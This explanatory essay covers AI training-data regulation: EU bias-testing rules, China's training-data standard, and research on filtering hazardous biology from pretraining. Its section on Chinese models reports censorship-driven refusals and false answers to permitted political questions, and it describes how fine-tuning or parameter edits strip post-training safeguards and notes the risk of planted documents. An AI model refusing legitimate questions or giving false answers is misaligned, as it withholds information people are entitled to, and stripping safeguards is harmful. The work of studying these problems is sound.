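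1. **Other data will not do.** The company has to show that it could not find and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Invented applications with different names might be enough to test the tool's reaction to names. The company would have a better case for using real health records to study career gaps.
2. **Limits on reuse, and strong security.** It has to restrict further use of the data and apply the latest security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. It could replace names with codes and store the health answers apart from the applications. It could not later use those answers to build a product that predicts sick leave.
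3. **Controlled access.** Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the company must document their access. A few analysts would probably be enough.
4. **No access for other parties.** The company may not pass the records to anyone else. Read literally, this rules out giving them to a hospital or an outside auditor.
5. **Deletion.** It has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
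6. **Written reasons.** Its records must explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data could not have served.

The amount of data that is strictly necessary depends on the size of the bias the company is looking for. If the tool shortlists 20% of applicants in general, a gap g in a group's shortlisting rate is two standard errors wide when the test includes about

n = 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 / g² = 0.64 / g²

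people from that group. That is 64 people for a gap of ten percentage points, 256 for five points and 1,600 for two. (The calculation assumes that there are so many other applicants that chance barely affects their rate.) Nobody can say how many of these records are strictly necessary without first deciding how small a gap matters, and Article 10 doesn't settle that.

Correcting a bias can take far more data than detecting it. A few hundred records may show that the tool marks down people who have been ill. But to give those people more weight in training, the company would need to know the health history of everyone in the training set. The requirement of strict necessity is a reason to prefer other remedies, such as preventing the tool from using career gaps, if they work as well.

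The ban on access by others is a practical problem because the hospitals are more likely than the company to hold the sensitive records. The 2026 amendment may solve this, since it also allows *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to process such data for bias checks. Each hospital could run the company's test on its own records and send back only the number of people in each group who applied and the number the tool shortlisted. The company could add up these counts from thirty hospitals without seeing anyone's record. A count of one or two people might still identify someone, so the hospitals would have to withhold very small counts or add noise to them, as Apple's devices do with their votes.

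Deleting the data protects the people who supplied it, but the company may have to ask for it again when it releases a new version. Article 4a permits the company to use sensitive data, but the company still has to obtain it. Applicants may refuse to tell a prospective employer about an illness, and those who agree may not be typical. The company could pay volunteers who consent, as Sony did for its face dataset, but people who are paid to write an application may not write it as they would for a job they wanted.

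### Other systems: permission without a duty

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk AI systems, and to developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply. The use must again be strictly necessary, and the suspected bias must be of the kinds that Article 10 covers. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, because bias in these can keep some groups from using public services.

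The paragraph also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. The developer of a chat assistant may therefore choose whether to test if its model gives worse advice to people of some religions. Testing costs money, requires guarding sensitive records, and may produce written evidence of a fault. Some developers will test anyway, to improve their products or avoid a scandal. But the wider permission only removes a legal obstacle, so it will do little to change companies that never wanted to test.

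### The dispute over "strictly necessary"

Article 10(5) of the original Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for bias checks when this was strictly necessary, under almost the same six conditions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with Article 4a, as part of a package to simplify the Act. The proposal extended the permission to all AI systems and models. It also lowered the test to "necessary" for high-risk developers and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

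The Commission argued that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination, and that systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. It also wanted to make it easier for companies to comply with data protection law. These are good reasons to widen the permission but weaker reasons to lower the test, and the recital on Article 4a doesn't explain the removal of the word "strictly".

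The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) replied in January 2026. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees data protection in the Union's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they supported the wider permission in principle. They reasoned that using sensitive data puts the people who supply it at some risk, but that undetected bias may be a greater risk to everyone whose data the finished system processes. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could be complete.

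But they wanted the strict test restored for all systems, high-risk or not. The law in principle forbids using sensitive data, so they argued that any exception should be narrow. To prevent abuse, they asked lawmakers to limit the permission for systems that are not high-risk to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and to give examples. They also found it unclear whether the Commission meant to allow bias checks on these systems or to require them.

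The disputed word probably matters less than it seems, because both versions required the developer to show that other data would not be enough, which already rules out using health records merely because they are convenient. The stricter test mainly affects how many records a developer may use and which categories it may ask about. Under that test, for instance, the nursing company would find it harder to justify asking about religion without some sign of religious bias. I think the EDPB and EDPS still had the better argument, because the proposal would have let far more organisations hold such records while weakening the test they had to pass.

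Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* reports that they restored the requirement of strict necessity. The final text applies this requirement in both paragraphs of Article 4a and settles that there is no duty to test other systems. It limits the permission for those systems to the kinds of bias that Article 10 covers. The two data protection bodies had asked for a requirement that the possible harm be serious, but the final text doesn't include one. The Commission kept the wider permission it had proposed. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

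### When the duties apply

The nursing company was originally due to comply with Article 10 from 2 August 2026. *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text that Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The lawmakers blamed late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards or other support was ready, and by these two dates at the latest. The final law fixes the dates, so developers know when the duties begin, but the standards may not be ready by then.

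Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. If the company starts selling its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new hospitals without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The rule doesn't specify whether retraining a tool on newer applications counts as a significant change, which could matter a great deal for tools that developers update every few months.

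Article 4a already applies, so the company can use sensitive records under the six conditions more than a year before it has to meet Article 10. Parliament and the Council wanted developers to be able to look for bias while they prepare.

### What general-purpose developers disclose

Article 10 covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models such as those behind chat assistants. Developers of general-purpose models must instead publish a summary of their training content. This duty already applies. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, shows how much the standard form reveals.

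The sources Anthropic lists include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, material licensed from rights holders, private datasets from other companies, and physical texts it acquired. Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, gathered web pages between March 2024 and July 2026, including technical documentation, reference works and mathematics sites. Anthropic also used synthetic text and images, some from models it has not released.

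Anthropic also trained on user data. Its training set may include chats and coding sessions if users send feedback or otherwise allow it, as well as data from employees' use of internal models. Apple, by contrast, reported in its January 2026 dataset disclosure that it had not trained on user data. But readers can't tell from Anthropic's summary how many users agreed, how they differ from those who refused, or how much their conversations counted in training.

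Anthropic reports that it deliberately included a diverse range of languages. It gives English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples of languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples with lower volumes. Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Breton has a tiny fraction of that, so the second group could cover very different amounts of text. In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, for example, the same list could include a language with 200 billion tokens (a 1% share) and one with 200 million (0.001%).

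The form asks for the size of the training data only in broad ranges. Anthropic selected the highest range for both text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and images (more than a billion). Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would fall in the same range for text. The next range down is wide, running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining data would fall within it, but they are public, so anyone can count what they contain.

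Anthropic describes its removal of illegal content in one sentence, which mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking. The company does not report how much it removed, how often the filters made mistakes or whether they removed more text by some groups than by others. OpenAI's word counts for DALL·E 2 and the audit of C4 revealed how filtering had changed those datasets. Without such figures, readers cannot tell whether Claude's filters had similar effects.

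Developers have some good reasons to keep the details private. The mix of data is valuable to competitors, and an exact list of sources would help anyone trying to plant harmful documents in them. These reasons are weaker for approximate shares of each language, or for the share of text that a filter removed. Publishing those figures would do little to help an attacker and would let outsiders see who was poorly represented. The form includes fairly detailed questions about website owners' requests to opt out, but none about groups of people.

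The lack of proportions could also affect high-risk systems. If the nursing company built its tool on Claude Opus 5, it could learn from the public summary that the training data included French, but not how much. Article 10 doesn't make clear how responsible the company would be for another developer's pretraining data. Under the 2026 amendment, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's developer needs to comply. With such an agreement, the nursing company could ask Anthropic for the share of French text. It would still have to test the finished tool on applications in French, whatever Anthropic answered.

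## China's standard for training data: a limit on each source

Unlike the European Union's AI Act, China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets numerical limits for training data. These limits mostly restrict what the data may contain and don't specify whom it should represent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

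### Who wrote the standard and who follows it

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard. Its drafters came from state institutes, universities and some of the companies that have to follow it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

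The standard mainly addresses public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes chatbots. The catalogue entry *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) lists it as a "recommended" standard, so it does not bind companies by itself. But rules from 2023 require such services to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The standard is partly meant to support that registration. Under its forerunner, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), companies were to assess themselves against its rules and submit the report when they registered. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

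### What counts as "illegal and unhealthy"

The word *ānquán* in the Chinese title means both safety and security. The drafters' English title uses "security", but CSET mostly uses "safety" because the text deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. The standard lists 31 risks. Text or images count as "illegal and unhealthy" training data if they involve any of 29 of these risks. The 29 fall into four groups.

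- **Politics and public order (8).** These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.
- **Discrimination (9).** The standard names ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, and adds a category for other kinds.
- **Commercial violations (5).** Examples are copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets.
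- **Violations of other people's rights (7).** Examples are defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to someone's health.

The other two risks, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones, matter for services such as medical advice. A racist essay, a pirated novel and a call for Tibetan independence would all count equally towards the limit. In its introduction to the standard's 2024 forerunner, CSET noted that other countries widely recognise some of the risks, such as copyright infringement and leaks of personal data, while others are specific to China's censored internet.

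### The data rules in order

A *source* can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. A company has to take these steps with each one.

1. **Sample the source before collecting from it.** If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from that source.
2. **Sample the collected data.** If the share is above 5% this time, the company may not train on anything from the source.
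3. **Filter everything that remains.** The company can use keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. **Use several sources** for each language and for each type of data, such as text, images and audio.
5. **Combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably"** if it uses any foreign data. "Foreign" includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

The standard also suggests how to test the resulting data. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

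SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a companion standard, repeats the 5% limit. It also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and text in each language counts as a separate type. Read literally, this requirement allows at most 100 sources per language, while a web crawl can contain millions of domains. A company could comply by treating a whole crawl as one source.

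Neither standard sets a ratio of foreign to domestic data. The rule requires some domestic data but does not require any foreign data. The October 2023 draft, by contrast, required companies to add more foreign-language content, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. The 2024 forerunner banned training on information that China's internet rules block. The 2025 rules on sources dropped that ban, though much blocked material would probably still count as illegal.

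The standard uses the word "representative" for the tools that detect forbidden content. A company's list of at least 10,000 keywords should be representative in the sense of covering the different risks, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Under the rules on sources, the data need only be diverse, and there is no minimum for any group of people or topic.

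### Sources near the limit pass or fail by chance

The standard does not fix how many documents a company must sample from a source. Suppose a company checks 400 and rejects the source if more than 20 are forbidden. If the true share is 5%, the standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. The table shows how often a source would pass one such check, and how often it would pass both the check before collection and a fresh one afterwards.

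| True share of forbidden documents | Passes one check | Passes both |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 98% |
| 4% | 87% | 76% |
| 5% | 56% | 31% |
| 6% | 23% | 6% |

Requiring two checks makes wrongful rejection more likely. A source at 4% is within the limit, but the company would reject it about a quarter of the time. Samples of 4,000 would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points and prevent most of these mistakes, but would require checking ten times as many documents from every source.

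Even with perfect measurement, the 5% limit would treat similar sources very differently. Suppose two websites have a million documents each, with 6% forbidden content on the first and 4% on the second. The company must reject the whole first site, including 940,000 acceptable documents, but can keep the second and filter it. If the filter catches three-quarters of the forbidden documents, about 1% of what remains on the second site is forbidden. The same filter would have reduced the first site's share to 1.6%, which is low enough to pass both final tests.

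There is a reasonable argument for rejecting whole sources anyway. Filters miss coded or implicit content, as the moderation classifiers did, so a site with a lot of detectable material may have more that nobody has detected. A limit on sources is also easy to write down and audit. But the result depends on how a company defines a source. Suppose an open dataset combines 100 websites of equal size, 90 of them with 2% forbidden content and ten with 20%. As one source, it has 3.8% and passes. If the company tests each domain separately, the ten worst sites fail. (A percentage limit is also a weak defence against planted documents, which can do damage in very small numbers, and the companion standard only recommends checking for them.)

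### Topics and groups at risk of removal

The rule removes everything a rejected source contains. If checkers judge that 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles harm China's "national image", a company also loses the paper's reporting on football, medicine and local schools. The remaining data on these subjects comes from publishers who rarely criticise the Chinese government.

False alarms can have the same effect. Suppose only 1% of a forum's posts are forbidden, but the keyword check also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured share is 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 6%, and the forum fails. Forums where people describe discrimination against them are especially likely to fail this way, because their posts quote insults that the keyword list has to include. C4's blocklist, which removed text in African American English at the highest rate, removed only individual pages, whereas under the Chinese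 rule a similar error rate could exclude a whole site.

Small languages are also at risk. A checker may treat text in Tibetan or Uyghur about autonomy as separatism, and there are far fewer websites in these languages than in Chinese. If a language has only three usable sources and two fail, the company no longer has several sources for that language and may have to leave it out. Weighting could not restore a topic or dialect that appeared only on the rejected sites.

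These effects follow from the rules, but nobody has measured their size. Doing so would require word counts from before and after filtering, like OpenAI's for DALL·E 2. The standard asks companies to keep records of their source checks but doesn't ask them to publish what they rejected.

### The duty to answer

A company could pass a safety test by making its model refuse every political question, so the standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse questions that are plainly extreme or plainly designed to produce illegal content, and answer all others. The suggested test draws at least 300 questions of each kind. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it must refuse and at most 5% of the others.

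The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. Separately, at least 90% of its answers to questions about the 31 risks must be free of those risks. A developer therefore needs training data about Chinese politics but must reject sources that contain much criticism of it.

The limit could increase the influence of official writing. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for passages that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the state. They found matches in 1.64% of documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. If the share for some topic were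 24%, and a company rejected sources containing half of the other documents and none of the official ones, official writing would make up 24 / (24 + 38), or about 39%, of what remained, though the company had added none. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so avoiding official websites would not remove most of this text.

### Chinese and other models on political questions

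Chinese models refuse more political questions than American ones. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

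The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes it unlikely that the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four based on a version from before the 2023 rules. But it also had academic origins, which could explain why it refused less.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with a better-controlled design. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the setting, for example from Beijing to Washington. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused more often when a request involved organising other people, even in support of the government. The evidence for an overall difference between countries was weaker. The gap between Chinese and American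 models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but with so few models this could easily be chance, and it vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political topics. The paper attributes two Chinese developers' low scores partly to censorship.

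Models from outside China also leave things out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages about political figures. They found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to the audience in the provider's home country.

### Pretraining or later training?

The 5% rule could affect a model's answers by removing knowledge from its pretraining data. Companies can also teach a model to refuse in post-training, or put a filter between the model and its users. The limited evidence on refusals mostly suggests that they come from these later steps.

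Pan and Xu reasoned that if gaps in Chinese-language text caused the refusals, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. This test is weaker evidence about the effect of the 5% rule, because the rule applies to sources in every language and could remove the same subject from both Chinese and English text.

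*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, more of the relevant keywords appeared in the reasoning, so the model had not simply lost the subject. (Some of the keywords could have come from the question.)

People can undo some of the censorship too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two ways of making R1 answer political questions. Some developers trained it on factual answers, which may have taught it the missing facts. Others edited or removed the parameters most associated with censorship. Because this second method supplies no new answers, its success is better evidence that the facts were already in the model. DeepSeek's own app also has filters, unrelated to the training data, that interrupt or overwrite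 answers.

Pretraining has a clearer effect on tone. Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents. The version trained on 6,400 state-scripted news articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had less effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had even less.

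Commercial models that China does not regulate show a similar pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They found the Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time when the question was about China, and about 50% of the time when it was about other subjects. Chinese web text may be friendlier to China for reasons other than state control, so this comparison is less conclusive than the experiment. The problem extends beyond China, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining data.

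None of these studies isolates the effect of the 5% rule. Many of the models were released before the 2025 standard took effect, and the Llama experiment added official text but did not remove critical sources. A direct test would train two models on the same crawl, one with the rejected sources and one without, and give both the same post-training. The model trained without those sources might give more wrong answers like the one about Liu Xiaobo, even if both models refused equally often.

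### Aims, criticism and enforcement

The authorities present the standard as a safety baseline for a technology that has brought many new cybersecurity risks. The companion standard says that training data directly determine the quality and safety of what a model generates. Much of the standard is uncontroversial. It requires consent for personal data, protects copyright and lets users easily refuse to have what they type used for training. It also requires companies to look for discriminatory text before training. Few other rules require this so explicitly.

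Critics object to putting political criticism in the same category as these harms. CSET points out in its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), a draft of the companion standard, that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. Pan and Xu add that censorship is harder to notice in a chatbot than on a blocked website, because the user still gets a reply. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may also pass on the censorship without knowing. Removing sources from pretraining could be especially hard to detect, since a model that never learned about an event has no information about it to withhold.

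CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The doubt seems more justified for the data rules than for the rules on answers. Officials can question a chatbot themselves, but they depend largely on the company's records and samples to check its training data. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that the CAC's audits focused heavily on how models answered politically sensitive questions.

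The CAC has paid some attention to data, however. During a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. As quoted by Pan and Xu, the report does not name the sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether BaiChuan removed pornography, pirated books or independent news.

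## Removing dangerous biology from training data

China's standard requires companies to leave out text that the state forbids. Some developers elsewhere choose to leave out part of biology because they worry that a model could help someone spread disease on purpose. This leaves a gap in the training set, like the missing gas leaks in the housing association's archive, but these developers create it deliberately because a model can't readily pass on what it never learned.

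The argument for removing dangerous biology from training data is strongest for open-weight models. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can screen requests with classifiers, close accounts and fix mistakes quickly. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the classifiers or train it to stop refusing, and the company can't recall the copies. Removing the data still offers some protection, because every copy has the same gaps in its knowledge.

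### A two-stage filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest public test in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted language models with little knowledge of one hazardous area of biology that were otherwise normal. Their training data had too many documents to check each one carefully, so they ran a quick check on all of them and a better one on those it flagged.

1. **A word list.** A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training set without further review. This settled the matter for about 92% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.
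2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and removed those that scored above a threshold. Its main job was to rescue ordinary biology that happened to use the same words.

The classifier needed 0.83% as much computing as training the language model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The main stage of training used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a later stage used 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist material. One model had unfiltered data. The "strong" filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the later one. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but used both checks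 in the later one, where it removed 4.96%. So the classifier cleared (9.36 − 4.96) / 9.36, or about 47%, of the documents that the word list flagged in the later stage.

In the weak version, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. These were mostly harmless texts from the same field, so science kept roughly its original share of the training data. Using average web pages instead would have reduced the amount of general biology in the data, even though the filter was aimed at one topic.

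The filters still removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but that only 44% of those it flagged belonged in that group. If the 44% figure held for the training data, the strong filter would have removed about 84,000 of every million documents, 47,000 of them harmless. The number of harmless documents removed could well be higher, because the unwanted topics are probably rarer on the web than in labelled test documents. As with the moderation classifier, the share of false alarms rises as the target gets rarer.

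### What the filtered models lost and kept

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of biological background knowledge. Experts wrote its questions to be harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

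The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models protected by *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. Filtering did not lower overall scores on tests of reading, everyday reasoning and general knowledge outside biology.

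Circuit breaking was therefore about as good as filtering when nobody tampered with the model, but filtering was much more durable. Earlier safeguards for open models had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training (a step is one small update to the parameters). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens chosen to restore the missing knowledge. Further training on unrelated, harmless text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Companies often train open models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard by accident.

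A likely explanation is that post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, so the knowledge remains for someone to uncover. A model trained on filtered data would first have to learn the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents that taught false biology. This brought no clear benefit and sometimes raised the models' scores on the unwanted topics. The researchers suspect that even wrong text in the style of a biology paper made the models better at guessing.

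Filtering seems to stop models from learning specific facts but not from learning bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic or generally harmful text from pretraining data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. A model may also need to have seen abuse to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

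The study is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but much weaker evidence about how far it lowers the risk of an attack. The models were small, and they were weaker than other open models of their size because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the original test. Multiple-choice questions also measure recall, which is only part of what a dangerous project would need.

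### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

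At the threshold they chose, the filter lowered accuracy on a test of hazard-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7,

or a third, of what the model knew beyond chance. General knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose and code showed no significant drop. Mathematics didn't either at this threshold, though its results were noisier.

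This effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models scored near chance on the harder test. The two experiments used different models and versions of the test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a filter that removes every document containing two suspect words will probably catch more than one that looks specifically for harmful content.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, classified these best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller model trained for the task. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried it as a second check on whatever the small model flagged. Unexpectedly, the language model trained on the data filtered this way knew slightly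 more about weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers attribute this to distribution shift, since real web pages differ from documents that a model writes. OpenAI had run into the same problem when it trained its moderation classifier on tweets.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents can only keep or remove a long article with one dangerous paragraph. Removing the article also removes its harmless text, but keeping it lets the model learn from the dangerous paragraph. Even short passages can matter. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

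In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters were too small to show any truly dangerous ability, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving related subjects such as biology. A classifier scored how medical each token was in context, because a word like "virus" can refer to a pathogen or to malicious software.

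They handled the medical tokens in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model could read the tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In *removal*, a blank marker replaced the tokens, so the model never saw them.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford measure the loss of medical ability as a slowdown, which is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. The model trained with token removal scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

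The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for developers of large models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Labelling errors are already a problem. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more harmless text and makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

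Token filtering was also harder to undo than *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest model size, restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. For document filtering the ratio was 1.5, far less than the advantage O'Brien and colleagues found over their post-training safeguards. The two studies differed in subject, models and the methods they compared with filtering, so developers shouldn't count on a tenfold gain.

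Removing a subject from training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions on that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that refusal in this task only requires a model to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, token filtering would help less when a developer wants a model to answer some questions on a filtered subject and refuse others. The filtered models did have trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

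### Models of genomes and proteins

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. They predict missing parts of a genome or protein as a language model predicts words, and scientists use them to judge the effects of mutations or design new molecules. Developers usually publish the models' parameters. The training data is easier to filter than text because public databases already record which organism a sequence came from, so developers can find viral sequences without training a classifier.

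Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe the data as a representative snapshot of genomes from all observed evolution, but they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) gives ethical and safety risks as the reason. The researchers then checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted these viruses' sequences poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

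ESM3-open, which designs proteins, has a similar gap. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, its developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on an American government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

The Evo 2 results don't show how much of the weakness came from the filter, because nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison with ESM-2, a family of smaller models, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained versions of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, and gave each the same amount of training.

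Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their predictions for other proteins. The loss in accuracy on viral proteins was greater in larger models. The table shows how much the models improved at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, measured by rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement.

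| Proteins | Improvement, all data | Improvement, viruses removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and lost nothing elsewhere. This is a cleaner separation than the text filters achieved. Papers on vaccines and on dangerous pathogens share much of their vocabulary and reasoning, whereas these models evidently learned little about human or bacterial proteins from viral ones.

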